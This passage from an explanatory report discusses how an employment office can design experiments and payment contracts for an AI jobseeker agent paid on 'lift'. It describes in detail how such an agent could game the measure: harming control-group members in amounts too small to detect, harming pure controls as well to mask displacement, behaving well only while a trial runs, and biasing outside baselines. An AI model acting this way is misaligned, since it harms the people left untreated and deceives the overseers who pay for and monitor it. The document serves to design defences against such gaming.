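Switching the agent on and off also works poorly in markets where people act slowly. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) rejects switchbacks for measuring effects on people who post jobs, because those effects take days to appear and the posters' behaviour changes little from one period to the next. *Unbiased Platform-Level Causal Estimation for Search Systems* (2025) describes price changes as another difficult case, since customers' expectations keep changing afterwards. At the employment office, if the carryover from a period with the agent lasted six months, a study 100 times that long would take 50 years.

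## Measure the spillover and test for interference

Cluster randomisation and switchbacks try to keep the agent's effects on untreated people out of the lift. A principal can instead measure those effects by letting treated and untreated people mix in some clusters. The usual method is two-stage randomisation. The principal first randomly assigns each cluster a saturation, the fraction of its people who will be treated, and then picks that fraction at random within the cluster. Some clusters get a saturation of zero, and these pure control clusters show how people do where nobody has the agent.

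The French job-search study used this design, with five saturations. So did a health trial in Honduras, reported in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, in which researchers randomised villages to a dosage and then randomised households within them. Researchers rarely conduct such trials, according to the vaccine-methods paper *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*.

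### Four effects from three averages

Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100. People in the pure control clusters average 50. In clusters where half the people have the agent, treated people average 58 and untreated people average 44. Data like these can separate four effects that Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined in 2008. Let saturation s be the share of people in a cluster who have the agent. Then Y(1, s) is the average welfare of treated people at saturation s, Y(0, s) is the average for untreated people there, and Y(0, 0) is the average for the pure controls.

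| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) | 58 − 44 = +14 |
| Indirect (the spillover) | Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0) | 44 − 50 = −6 |
| Total | Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0) | 58 − 50 = +8 |
| Overall | s × Y(1, s) + (1 − s) × Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0) | 51 − 50 = +1 |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect one. The direct effect is the lift within the half-treated clusters. In a cluster of 100 people, a contract based on the direct effect would pay for 700 units of welfare (50 clients times 14), although the cluster gained only 100. Comparing the clients with pure controls, which measures the total effect, would help, but the office would still pay for 400 units because the total effect excludes the 300 units the other 50 people lost.

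The overall effect is the one a government usually cares about, but it is defined only for a given way of assigning the treatment (*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, 2016). The +1 in the example applies to one particular saturation, so the office can't infer from it what would happen if everyone had the agent.

*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) uses stylised cases to show how badly the lift can track the overall effect as saturation rises. With a measles vaccine, the lift is large when few people are vaccinated and approaches zero when most are, because herd immunity then protects everyone else. An agent paid on lift would therefore earn less per client the closer it came to ending measles. The paper's other two cases, deworming and job training that creates no jobs, resemble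 the Kenyan schools and the town with 100 vacancies.

### How many clusters to leave alone

Pure control clusters are expensive, because everyone in them goes without the agent. Baird and her co-authors worked out how many a researcher needs. If the researcher cares equally about the total effect and the spillover, the most precise design has only one saturation besides zero, and that saturation is 50%. The best share of clusters to leave as pure controls is

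ψ = [−κ + √(κ² + (1 − ρ)κ)] / (1 − ρ), where κ = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Here n is the number of people per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two people in the same cluster. The share is 41% when ρ is zero and rises to 50% as ρ approaches one. It is always more than a third because the pure controls are the baseline for both the treated people and the untreated people around them.

For the employment office's 50 towns of 200 jobseekers, with a correlation of 0.05, the formula gives 49%, so the office would leave about 25 towns without the agent and treat half the jobseekers in the other 25. The agent would serve 2,500 people instead of 8,000. With an employment rate of about 42%, the paper's formulas imply a standard error of 3.3 points for the spillover. The standard error of the lift is only 1.4 points, because local conditions affect clients and non-clients in the same town alike and cancel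 when the office subtracts one group's rate from the other's. The office would measure the misleading lift more than twice as precisely as the spillover that could correct it.

If untreated people really lost two points, the office would have about a 9% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,100 towns. Smaller clusters help much more than extra people. If the office could divide the same 10,000 jobseekers into 500 occupational groups of 20, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, as long as rivals stayed in the same group and the correlation didn't rise.

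The office can also treat more than half of each town. In clusters this large, raising the saturation from 50% to 80% increases the standard error of the spillover estimate only from 3.3 to 3.5 points. That loss of precision is probably worth accepting to measure spillover at the saturation the contract will use.

Using several saturations shows whether the spillover grows as more people are treated, but it makes the estimates of the total effect and the spillover less precise. Baird and colleagues compare designs with 100 clusters of ten people and a correlation of 0.1. With one saturation of 50%, both estimates have a standard error of 0.097 standard deviations. With the five equally spaced saturations of the French study, the standard error is 0.113 for the total effect and 0.120 for the spillover. A principal who mainly fears harm to untreated people might prefer a single saturation slightly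 below 50%. For a researcher who gives the spillover twice as much weight as the total effect, the best choice is 41%.

As in France, the saturation that matters is the treated share of everyone competing for jobs, including people not on the register. Baird and her co-authors cite a study that sampled every fourth household in a neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80% of those, so the true saturation was 20%. If only a quarter of a town's jobseekers are on the register, treating half the register treats an eighth of the town's jobseekers.

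Calculating the margins of error also requires an assumption about who affects whom. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) makes the common assumption of stratified interference, under which a person's outcome depends on how many others in the cluster are treated but not on which ones. Without such an assumption, the averages are still unbiased, but there is no valid estimate of their variance. Baird and her co-authors require only that this assumption hold on average. An agent that takes jobs mainly from the rivals of a few favoured clients would violate stratified interference.

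### Testing by redrawing the lottery

A principal without pure controls can still test whether people affect one another. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) starts from a test that redraws the lottery many times and keeps the recorded outcomes fixed. The city could use the same kind of test for its switchback.

Keeping every outcome fixed makes sense only if the hypothesis is that the agent affects nobody. If the hypothesis is only that there are no spillovers, the agent may still help its own clients, so nobody knows what Ana's outcome would have been if the lottery had left her out. Athey and her co-authors solve this by redrawing only part of the lottery. At the employment office, the test would go as follows.

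1. Choose some of the jobseekers as focal people, without looking at their outcomes.

2. Calculate a measure of spillover among them, such as the employment rate of focal people with many treated rivals minus that of focal people with few.

3. Keep the focal people's own assignments fixed and redraw everyone else's, using the original odds.

4. Recalculate the measure for each redraw. If people don't affect one another, the focal people's outcomes would have been the same in all of them.

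5. Count how often the measure is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If that happens in 200 of 10,000 redraws, the p-value is 0.02.

The p-value is exact for any network and any sample size. The researcher can adapt the test to check whether effects reach friends of friends, or whether only the number of treated neighbours matters. The choice of focal people affects the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real spillover, but not its validity.

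The main weakness of this test is low statistical power. Suppose each jobseeker has 50 rivals and the office treats 80% of the register by individual lottery. The share of a person's rivals who have the agent will then usually be between 74% and 86%, so nearly everyone faces about the same competition. If having all one's rivals treated lowers the chance of a job by 2.5 points, a comparison among 5,000 focal people would estimate that effect with a standard error of about 12 points, so the test would almost never detect it. Randomising saturation solves this by creating some places with many treated rivals and others with few.

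### Running two designs side by side

Airbnb's fee experiment ran individual and cluster randomisation together to measure the bias. LinkedIn had already used the same comparison to test for interference, since the two estimates should agree on average if there is none. *Detecting Network Effects*, by Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, describes the design, which randomly assigns equal-sized clusters of users to two arms, one randomised by individual and the other by cluster.

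The companion paper, *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2017), shows that the expected gap is roughly δk in the linear model used earlier for the towns. Clusters that contain more of each person's contacts therefore make the test more sensitive, but poor clusters don't cause false alarms. With a normal approximation, the researcher declares interference when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A more cautious version without that approximation requires a gap of about 4.5 standard errors.

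In August 2016 the researchers applied this to a change in LinkedIn's feed ranking. They expected strong interference, because users who see better posts share more of them with their contacts. They grouped users into 3,000 clusters, which kept 28% of connections inside a cluster. Each arm had several million users. The outcome was the change in a user's activity over two months, multiplied by an undisclosed constant.

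| | Individual estimate minus clustered estimate | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | −3.3 | 0.68 |
| Two months after | −16.4 | 0.048 |

The negative sign is what we would expect if control users benefit from their contacts' better feeds, because individual randomisation would then understate the effect. But the evidence is borderline. The p-value calculated from the paper's rounded figures is closer to 0.054, and only one of the two experiments that Saveski and his co-authors report had a significant result.

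Facebook later made side-by-side trials the default in its system for such experiments. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports several experiments with substantial interference.

The same test would be much noisier at the employment office, which has 50 towns rather than 3,000 clusters. If the office randomised individuals in 25 towns and whole towns in the other 25, with 80% treated in each arm, the gap between the two estimates would have a standard error of about six points. Under the earlier assumptions about rivals, the true gap would be about two points. The office would detect it 6% of the time, barely more often than it would find a gap if there were none.

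### What the 2026 methods add

Randomization tests can do more than detect interference. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, develop a test of whether any untreated person's spillover exceeds a limit chosen in advance. If the office measured weeks out of work, it could test the claim that the agent added no more than one week to any untreated person's time out of work. They also provide a test of the hypothesis that raising saturation never makes any untreated person's outcome worse. This test suits a lift contract well because rejecting the hypothesis would show that a higher saturation left at least some untreated people worse off.

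*Randomization tests for model specification in causal inference under network interference* (2026) presents tests of whether a researcher has assumed the right mechanism of interference, for example that it comes only from immediate neighbours. An office that corrects its payments with a model of who competes with whom could use these tests to check the model.

After a test finds no spillovers, many researchers would use the same data to analyse the direct effect as if spillovers were absent. Untreated people's results enter both the spillover and the lift, so the luck that lets an experiment pass the test can also distort the lift. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) accounts for this by recalculating the p-value for the direct effect using only those redraws in which the experiment would also have passed.

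### Small harms that earn large payments

Researchers designed these tests for interference that nobody is trying to hide. An agent that profits from interference could keep each person's loss too small to detect.

In a program with 9,000 treated people and 1,000 controls, measured on a welfare scale with a standard deviation of 10, the control average has a standard error of 10/√1,000, or 0.32. If the agent makes each control person worse off by 0.5, the control average falls by about 1.6 standard errors. A conventional test would miss a drop of that size about 65% of the time, even if the office knew exactly what the control average should have been. The controls lose 500 units of welfare in total, while the office pays for an extra 0.5 on each of 9,000 clients, or 4,500 units that the clients never gained.

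The next table keeps the population at 10,000 and shows the harm that the same test would catch half the time.

| Controls | Harm to each control person | Total harm | Extra units the office pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 196 | 19,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 620 | 5,580 |
| 3,000 | 0.36 | 1,070 | 2,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.28 | 1,390 | 1,390 |

To have an 80% chance of catching a harm of 0.5, the office would need about 3,100 controls.

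It could also reverse the burden of proof and make the company show that the controls lost less than 0.5 on average. With 1,000 controls, though, a company whose agent did no harm would fail about half the time.

Combining several contracts is more promising. Four contracts of this size would halve the standard error, and the office would catch a harm of 0.5 almost 90% of the time. The agent could respond by halving the harm, which would bring the chance of detection back to 35%. But it would then earn only twice as much from harm over four contracts as it had from one, while an honest agent would earn four times as much from help. As more contracts are pooled, harm that is likely to escape detection becomes a smaller share of the agent's income. This works only if the office correctly estimates how the controls should have done, since an error that recurs in every contract doesn't average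 out.

### Harm that looks like a direct effect

Even with a larger sample, a test for interference can miss harm to the control group. Suppose the agent lowers the employment rate among people it doesn't serve by two percentage points, wherever they live and whoever their rivals are. Ben's result then depends only on whether he has the agent, not on anyone else's assignment. The no-interference assumption holds, so a test of it should detect no violation.

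| How untreated people lose | Spillover measured against pure controls | Redrawing the lottery | Individual and clustered designs side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients win jobs from rivals in their own town | Negative | Can detect it if people differ in how many rivals are treated | Estimates differ |
| The agent harms all untreated people equally, but only in towns it serves | Negative | Finds nothing within those towns | Estimates differ |
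| The agent harms all untreated people equally in every town | Zero | Finds nothing | Estimates agree |

All these methods compare one allocation of the agent with another. In the last row, the agent does the same damage under every allocation, so only data unaffected by the agent could reveal it. The pure control clusters were meant to provide that data, but they can do so only if the agent does not affect them.

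An agent can therefore hide displacement by harming pure controls as well. In the example with averages of 50, 58 and 44, suppose it also lowers the pure controls to 44. The measured spillover changes from −6 to zero, and the measured overall effect from +1 to +7. The office would conclude that the agent had harmed nobody and had helped the average person seven times as much as it did. An agent can also use this method to pass a side-by-side test. When its clients gain at local rivals' expense, the lift in the individual arm is inflated. The agent can make the arms agree by lowering results in the control towns, which it can recognise because it has no clients there.

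EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from a research network on governance and politics, explains that a researcher who drops the no-interference assumption replaces it with an assumption of "no unmodeled spillovers", which is often untestable. Two-stage designs usually assume that nothing done in one cluster affects another. The office can partly test that assumption by checking whether pure control towns near the agent's clients do worse than distant ones. This would detect harm from clients commuting to the next town for work, but not from an agent discouraging jobseekers through a website that people in every town can read.

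### After the test

An agent can also behave well until the test is over. Suppose the office runs a two-stage trial for six months, finds no spillover, and then pays on the simple lift for three years. The trial shows what the agent did while half-treated towns and pure controls existed. It is weak evidence of how a later version would behave, how the same version would behave once it can tell that the trial has ended, or what would happen once the service has grown from 2,500 clients to 8,000.

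The office would do better to keep some pure control clusters for as long as it pays on lift, and to repeat the tests on each period's data. The redrawing test is valid for any focal people chosen without regard to outcomes, so the office can pick them at random after the period ends, when it is too late for the agent to avoid affecting them.

### Warning signs outside the experiment

A forecast may be the best evidence of what would have happened without the agent. Before the contract starts, someone independent of the company predicts the control group's results, using past records and data from places the agent can't reach. If the control group then does worse than predicted, the agent may have harmed it.

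Such a forecast, like the comparison with the previous year's register, is rarely precise enough to be conclusive. Suppose the forecast for the employment office's 2,000 controls is 42%, with a standard error of one point, and the agent has lowered their true rate to 40%. After allowing for sampling error in the control group, the office would find a statistically significant shortfall only about 27% of the time. A lower threshold makes more sense for opening an investigation than for imposing a penalty. If the office investigated every shortfall larger than one combined standard error, it would catch this case about 64% of the time and investigate a harmless agent about 16% of the time.

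The forecast must also rely only on information the agent can't influence. A forecaster who updates the prediction with the number of local job vacancies would miss the harm if the agent had talked employers out of advertising them.

Another sign is a lift that grows while clients do no better.

| Quarter | Clients in work | Controls in work | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 42% | 4 points |
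| 2 | 46% | 41% | 5 points |
| 3 | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| 4 | 46% | 39% | 7 points |

The whole increase comes from the control group. This could be innocent, since an agent that protected its clients from a recession would produce the same figures. But a recession would also lower employment in cities that have never had the agent. If employment there held steady, the office should find out what happened to its controls before paying for the extra three points.

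If the office surveys only some of its controls, it can use payroll records to compare them with the rest. The two groups should do about equally well if the survey sample is random. If the surveyed controls do clearly worse, the most likely explanation other than chance is that the agent, or someone working for the company, knew who was on the survey list.

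## Write the payment rule and limit the agent's reach

Monitoring can warn the employment office that something has gone wrong, but often only after the agent has earned the money. The office can also rewrite the contract so that the agent gains less, or nothing, when the control group does badly. The simplest repair adds one term to the payment:

Pay = b × [T − (p/(1 − p)) × C + k × (C − C*)]

As before, b is the rate per unit of welfare, p is the treated share, and T and C are the total welfare of the treated people and the control group. C* is an estimate of what C would have been without the agent, based on data the agent can't affect. The office chooses k.

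Each unit lost in the control group now changes the agent's pay by b × (p/(1 − p) − k), so the agent stops profiting from harm when k reaches p/(1 − p). At k = 1/(1 − p), the agent loses b for each unit the control group loses, the same amount it earns for each unit a client gains. These two values of k are 9 and 10 with a 10% holdout, and 4 and 5 with the office's 20% holdout.

| What happens | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
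|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client gains a job | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| A control person loses a job | +$4,000 | +$2,000 | $0 | −$1,000 |
| A job moves from a control person to a client | +$5,000 | +$3,000 | +$1,000 | $0 |
| A free guide adds 80 client jobs and 20 control jobs | $0 | +$40,000 | +$80,000 | +$100,000 |
| A recession that C* misses costs everyone three points | $0 | −$120,000 | −$240,000 | −$300,000 |

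The payment rule should make transfers of jobs between the groups unprofitable, as well as harm. At k = 4, the agent still earns $1,000 for moving a job from a control person to a client, although the city gains nothing. At k = 5, it earns the same amount for a new job whether a client or a control person gets it, and nothing for a transfer. Above k = 5, it profits from moving jobs from clients to control people, earning $1,000 per job at k = 6.

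In the earlier example, the office paid $480,000 for a six-point lift, although the agent had added only 280 jobs. If k = 5 and C* is based on the true 42% who would have been in work without the agent, the office deducts $200,000 for the 40 jobs the control group lost and pays $280,000.

### Why the noise comes back

At k = 1/(1 − p), the formula simplifies to

Pay = b × [T + C − C*/(1 − p)].

T + C is the welfare of everyone on the register. The control group is a share 1 − p of the register, so C*/(1 − p) is the outside estimate for everyone. The office now pays for the overall effect, and the control group no longer sets the baseline. Its members count the same as clients, and the office could give the agent to all 10,000 people and use the same formula.

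The correction also exposes the agent to losses in a recession, as the last row of the table shows. A recession lowers employment in both groups, so it cancels out of the lift, but it reduces the corrected payment unless C* falls too. Raising k by one cuts the agent's reward for each lost control-group job by $1,000, but it also adds $60,000 to the agent's loss in the table's recession. The office can't avoid this tradeoff, because it can't tell from the control group's employment rate whether the agent or the economy lowered it.

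The economist Bengt Holmström's work on incentives explains why this trade-off arises. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes an agent whose output is the sum of its effort and luck. A further measurement is worth putting in the contract only if it adds information about what the agent did. Other people's results can do that indirectly, by showing how much luck was involved. His paper *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) had already concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that relative pay is useful only as a source of this information.

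A control group the agent can't affect is an ideal measure of luck. If the agent can affect the control group, a low control rate could mean a bad year, which should raise the agent's pay for a given result, or harm by the agent, which should lower it. The outside estimate has to distinguish a bad year from harm.

Holmström also finds that noise does no harm when the agent is risk-neutral. The principal can let the agent keep the whole output in return for a fixed sum, and the agent will then make the best choices. The corrected formula at k = 5 has this form, with the outside estimate as the fixed sum. A company with contracts in 30 cities might not mind bad luck in one of them, but it would charge more to bear the risk of a national recession, which would hit all 30 at once.

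The formula also resembles the payments that the economist Theodore Groves proposed in the 1970s to make people take account of one another's interests. A Groves payment gives each participant the value that everyone else receives, adjusted by an amount the participant can't influence. The best-known version subtracts what the others would have had without the participant, so each person ends up with their own contribution to the total. A Groves scheme can calculate that amount from the preferences the other participants report, but the employment office has to estimate how the city would have fared without the agent.

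For the agent's incentives, the outside estimate's independence matters more than its accuracy. If C* is too low, the office overpays, but by the same amount whatever the agent does. If C* is too high, a company may refuse the contract, or it may sign and find its pay stuck at zero, which leaves it little to lose from a gamble.

The fairness of the payment still depends on how accurate the outside estimate is. If that estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the corrected payment has a standard error of about $112,000, compared with $98,000 for a payment based on the ordinary lift. At three points, the corrected payment's standard error rises to about $304,000. Below about 0.85 points, the corrected payment is less noisy than the ordinary one because it no longer depends on chance variation among only 2,000 controls.

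The office can remove much of the shared noise by adjusting C* for changes in employment in other cities. Suppose employment among similar jobseekers falls by three points in cities that have never had the agent, so the office lowers C* from 42% to 39%. If the recession has also cut the clients' rate from 46% to 43% and the controls' from 40% to 37%, the average over the whole register is 41.8%. That is 2.8 points above C*, so the agent again earns $280,000. The other cities now replace the control group as the comparison, so how well the contract works depends on which cities the office chooses.

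### What the other repairs stop, and what they cost

| Repair | What it stops | What still pays | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on the overall effect in served towns, compared with pure control towns | Profit from moving jobs between people in the same town | Harm in the control towns | Whole towns go without, and the estimate is noisy |
| Deduct the measured spillover | Harm to the people the office measures, if the rate is high enough | Harm to anyone it doesn't measure | A second, less precise measurement |
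| Cap the payment | Harm once the lift reaches the cap | Harm below the cap | No reward for further help |
| Enlarge the holdout | The extra weight on each control person | Harm, at the same rate as help with a 50% holdout | More people go without |
| Void the payment if control welfare falls below a floor | Large, visible harm | Harm that stays above the floor | An honest agent can lose everything in a bad year |
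| Use a baseline from beyond the agent's reach | Profit from lowering the control group's results | Influencing the baseline | Forecast errors, or an imperfect match |

If the agent is paid on the overall effect in served towns and ten of the 50 towns are controls, as before, it still earns $4,000 for each job lost in a control town. With 25 served towns and 25 control towns, it earns $1,000. The standard error of the estimate also drops from 4.1 points to 3.3, if the outcomes of two people in the same town have a correlation of 0.05. But the agent then serves 5,000 people instead of 8,000.

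A cap works when the agent does much better than the contract requires, as in the Village Enterprise bond, but a principal can't count on that. A floor on the control rate has a similar weakness. Suppose the office voids the payment if the control rate is more than three points below a forecast with a standard error of one point. An honest agent that raises its clients' employment by four points would lose its payment about 2% of the time and earn about $310,000 on average. If it also lowered the control rate by two points, it would lose its payment 25% of the time but still earn more, about $340,000 on average. With the floor 1.5 points below the forecast, the same harm would reduce average earnings from about $250,000 to $150,000, but an honest agent would lose its payment about one time in six. When the control rate falls below the floor, it is therefore better to hold the payment and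 investigate than to cancel it.

Deductions are easy to set too low. If the office charges the agent $1,000 for each job the control group loses, to match the $1,000 it pays for each job a client gains, k is only 1. The agent still makes $3,000 from each lost job, because the loss has already added $4,000 to the lift payment. Keeping back a flat 30% of every payment as an allowance for spillovers doesn't help either, because the agent then earns $700 for helping a client and $2,800 for harming a control person, the same ratio as before. The deduction has to rise with the damage, so someone has to measure the damage.

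### Leakage deductions in forest carbon

Buyers of forest-carbon credits have used such deductions for years. Under schemes known as REDD+, a project earns credits for the tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions it avoids by preventing deforestation. Its credits equal the emissions expected without the project (the baseline) minus its actual emissions and several deductions. One deduction is for leakage, which is deforestation that the project displaces to somewhere else. Loggers may move outside the project's boundary, or a timber shortage may raise production far away.

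Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023) summarises research the campaign group commissioned from the University of California, Berkeley, on the four most common sets of rules. These rules, from Verra, the largest certifier, prescribed leakage deductions of 10% to 70%, but projects deducted only 4.4% on average. Many used exceptions that allowed very low deductions or none. One of the four sets left out leakage through markets, and none covered leakage to other countries.

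In the briefing's example of a baseline, a 100,000-hectare forest with 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, losing 1% of its area a year, would emit 300,000 tonnes annually. A project that halved the loss could claim 150,000 credits a year before deductions. Leakage at 4.4% would remove 6,600 of them, and leakage at 40% would remove 60,000.

In forest carbon credits, inflated baselines did more damage than missing deductions. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 early projects. Most of the projects worked, since 36 had less deforestation than similar land elsewhere. But the 44 projects together claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. A few very large projects account for much of that figure, and the average ratio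 per project was 4.1.

The projects had chosen their own reference areas and models for predicting deforestation. One project in Peru used land just outside its boundary. The forest there was on average 14 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, a proxy for remoteness, while the forest inside the project was more than 25 hours away. Forest that is easier to reach is easier to clear, so the comparison made the project look better than it was. Across the 17 projects with mapped reference areas, the median deforestation rate was 0.69% a year in those areas and 0.41% in independently matched ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

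Even with the reference area fixed, a project could choose among approved methods. The Berkeley researchers recalculated seven permitted baselines for each of four projects, and on average the highest was 14 times the lowest. Swinfield and colleagues attribute most of the excess credits to the choices of reference area and method, though they are very uncertain how much each contributed. They add that the certifiers also had a financial interest in issuing more credits.

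In its reply to the Berkeley research, Verra said that it had strengthened its rules on leakage and baselines. Its new method takes several choices away from projects. According to Verra's *VM0048 VMD0055 Summary of Public Comments*, Verra now sets the boundaries of the region used for the baseline, partly so that projects don't appear to be gaming them. It also supplies the figures for leakage beyond a project's immediate surroundings, according to its *Corrections and Clarifications to VMD0055*. The industry's integrity council, ICVCM, approved the method for unplanned deforestation, with conditions, in its *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025). The method has little track record because it became fully operational only in June 2025, in two Brazilian states, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions*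 (2025).

An employment office should expect the same pressure on C*. If the agent's company can propose the comparison cities, the forecasting model or the list of permitted exceptions, it has a reason to propose the ones that pay it the most.

### Who can move an outside baseline

Even if the company doesn't make these choices, it can still influence the outside estimate. With k = 5, each point off that estimate is worth $100,000 to the company, which could lower it before the contract starts. If the company already runs the city's job board, neglecting the board this year would lower next year's baseline.

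*Strategyproof Decision-Making in Panel Data Settings and Beyond* (Harris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem. A principal uses people's past results to predict how each would respond to different treatments, then assigns each person a treatment. Someone who knows this can change their behaviour in advance, for example by using a shop less to get a larger discount. The paper proves that if there are only two treatments, and people can distort their results only by a limited amount, some rule always gives each person the right treatment anyway. The rule moves the dividing line between the two treatments to allow for the distortion. With three or more treatments, such a rule may not exist.

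That result is about assigning treatments, so it doesn't directly cover payments. A payment can take thousands of values, so moving a single cutoff probably wouldn't protect it. The office would do better to use records from before anyone knew a contract was likely.

A company can also choose when and where to sign. If the baseline is a city's average employment rate over the past five years, and the company expects the rate to rise by two points anyway, it would collect $200,000 for a rise it did not cause. Swinfield and colleagues raise this concern about the new forest rules, which predict deforestation from a region's past average. Regions may enrol when they expect deforestation to fall, or clear more land beforehand to raise the average. In regions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. Enrolling regions at random would remove the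 systematic part of the error. A national government could draw lots to decide which cities get the agent first.

The researchers would prefer to set baselines afterwards, using what happened in similar places without a project. This accounts for recessions and policy changes, but the project may have affected those places through leakage. If the baseline is instead a forecast fixed in advance, the agent can't change it after signing, but it also won't adjust for a recession or policy change.

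A large comparison group helps protect a baseline taken from other places. If the comparison cities have 500,000 jobseekers in total, one lost job there lowers the estimate for the office's 10,000 people by enough to earn the agent only $20. This protection disappears if many contracts share the same comparison group. A company with 50 such contracts would earn $1,000 from the same lost job. A large group also doesn't protect against influence that reaches everyone, such as a national website that discourages jobseekers. A website that lowered employment in the comparison cities by one percentage point would add $100,000 to the pay from each contract.

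The outside records that Wang and colleagues suggest can come from a trial of something quite different, because the principal only needs to know how people do without treatment. The employment office, for example, could use the untreated group from such a trial.

### Keep the agent away from the control group

Limiting what the agent knows and does can make it harder for the agent to harm the control group, whatever the payment formula. Keeping the list of controls secret is a first step, but it is weak protection by itself because the agent has to know whom it serves. If it also knows who is on the register, it can work out that everyone on it who isn't a client is a control.

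Hiding the whole register is more effective. Suppose a city has 40,000 jobseekers, with 10,000 on the register and 8,000 of those as clients. An agent that doesn't know who is registered has 32,000 possible targets, of whom only 2,000 are controls. Harming one at random earns it $250 on average, instead of the $4,000 it would earn by harming a known control. That is the same as if all 32,000 were in the holdout. The method fails for a retailer that puts every customer in the experiment, because every shopper without the assistant is then a control. It also fails if jobseekers tell employers or chatbots that they are on the register.

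The office can also keep the copy of the agent that helps Ana from knowing who the other 7,999 clients are, and do the same for every other client. Without that list, the agent can't steer clients away from each other and towards vacancies where their rivals are controls. But the city would also lose useful coordination, such as spreading applicants sensibly across employers.

Someone else should collect the results, for a fee that doesn't depend on them. That party should contact both groups in the same way and keep the control group's records on systems the agent can't enter. The contract should also require anonymised data and calculations that an outsider can check, because formal independence isn't enough. The Berkeley researchers found auditors who treated their work as box-ticking, and when the researchers asked 12 forest projects for the data behind their carbon estimates, none agreed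 to share it.

The right limits on contact depend on the service. The office could forbid the agent from messaging people who aren't clients, advising employers about applicants it doesn't represent, or changing the job board. It could also limit the number of applications per client so that employers don't stop reading them. But a ban on contact with non-clients would also forbid the free guide, unless the office published it. Nor would a ban on contact prevent displacement, because Ana can take the job Ben wanted without the agent contacting him.

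### Train the agent on a different number

The company can also change what the agent learns to pursue. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses situations where part of the world is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. It uses a causal diagram with arrows leading from the agent's action to its reward. If a path runs from the action through some variable to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. To cut the path, the method calculates the reward during training as if the variable had the value it would have had under some default action.

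For a lift payment, the variable to protect is the control group's welfare. Replacing C with C* in the original formula gives a training reward of

b × [T − (p/(1 − p)) × C*].

This is the corrected payment at k = p/(1 − p). The agent neither gains nor loses if the control group's results fall, even if it caused the fall.

The paper's first example illustrates the limitation with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained by the new method takes the long path, because its training reward is calculated as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing them. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the same agent takes the short path and has no reason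 to help them out.

A second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles, where users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The method slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only where its side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition they call stability and consider hard to prove.

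A job market with few vacancies does not meet that condition, because ordinary help for clients takes jobs from other people. The method suits an agent that helps people take their medicines, where the main need would be to remove any incentive to mislead the control group. For the employment office, the method is at best part of the solution, alongside a charge for displacement.

The method also needs a causal model of the job market and a way to simulate what would have happened under the default action, since experiments alone generally can't reveal that. It applies only to training, so if the office still pays the company on the ordinary lift, managers may choose a version of the agent that harms the control group.

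### A checklist for the contract

1. Ask whether the job needs a payment for lift at all. Holmström concludes that inside firms it is usually best to avoid strong financial incentives, and sometimes to avoid performance pay altogether. If clients compete for a fixed supply and no outside baseline exists, a flat fee is safer.

2. Choose the source of C* before inviting bids, use data from before the contract was in prospect, and give the company no say in the choice.

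3. Set k at 1/(1 − p) if the outside estimate is good to about a point. If it is much worse, enlarge the holdout or pay a lower rate before reducing k, because any k below p/(1 − p) leaves a profit in harm.

4. Work out in money what the agent would earn from one lost control job, one job moved to a client, and a one-point error in C*. If any of these is worth more than real help that takes the same effort, change the terms.

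5. Hide the register, separate the agent's clients from one another, and hire someone on a fixed fee to measure the results.

6. List every channel through which the agent can reach people it doesn't serve. Close those that clients don't need and keep logs of the rest.

7. Require the company to train and select the agent without rewarding it for lower control results, and let an outside reviewer check this.

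8. Hold back part of the payment until a later survey that the company can't time, and spend some of it on finding out what happened to the controls.
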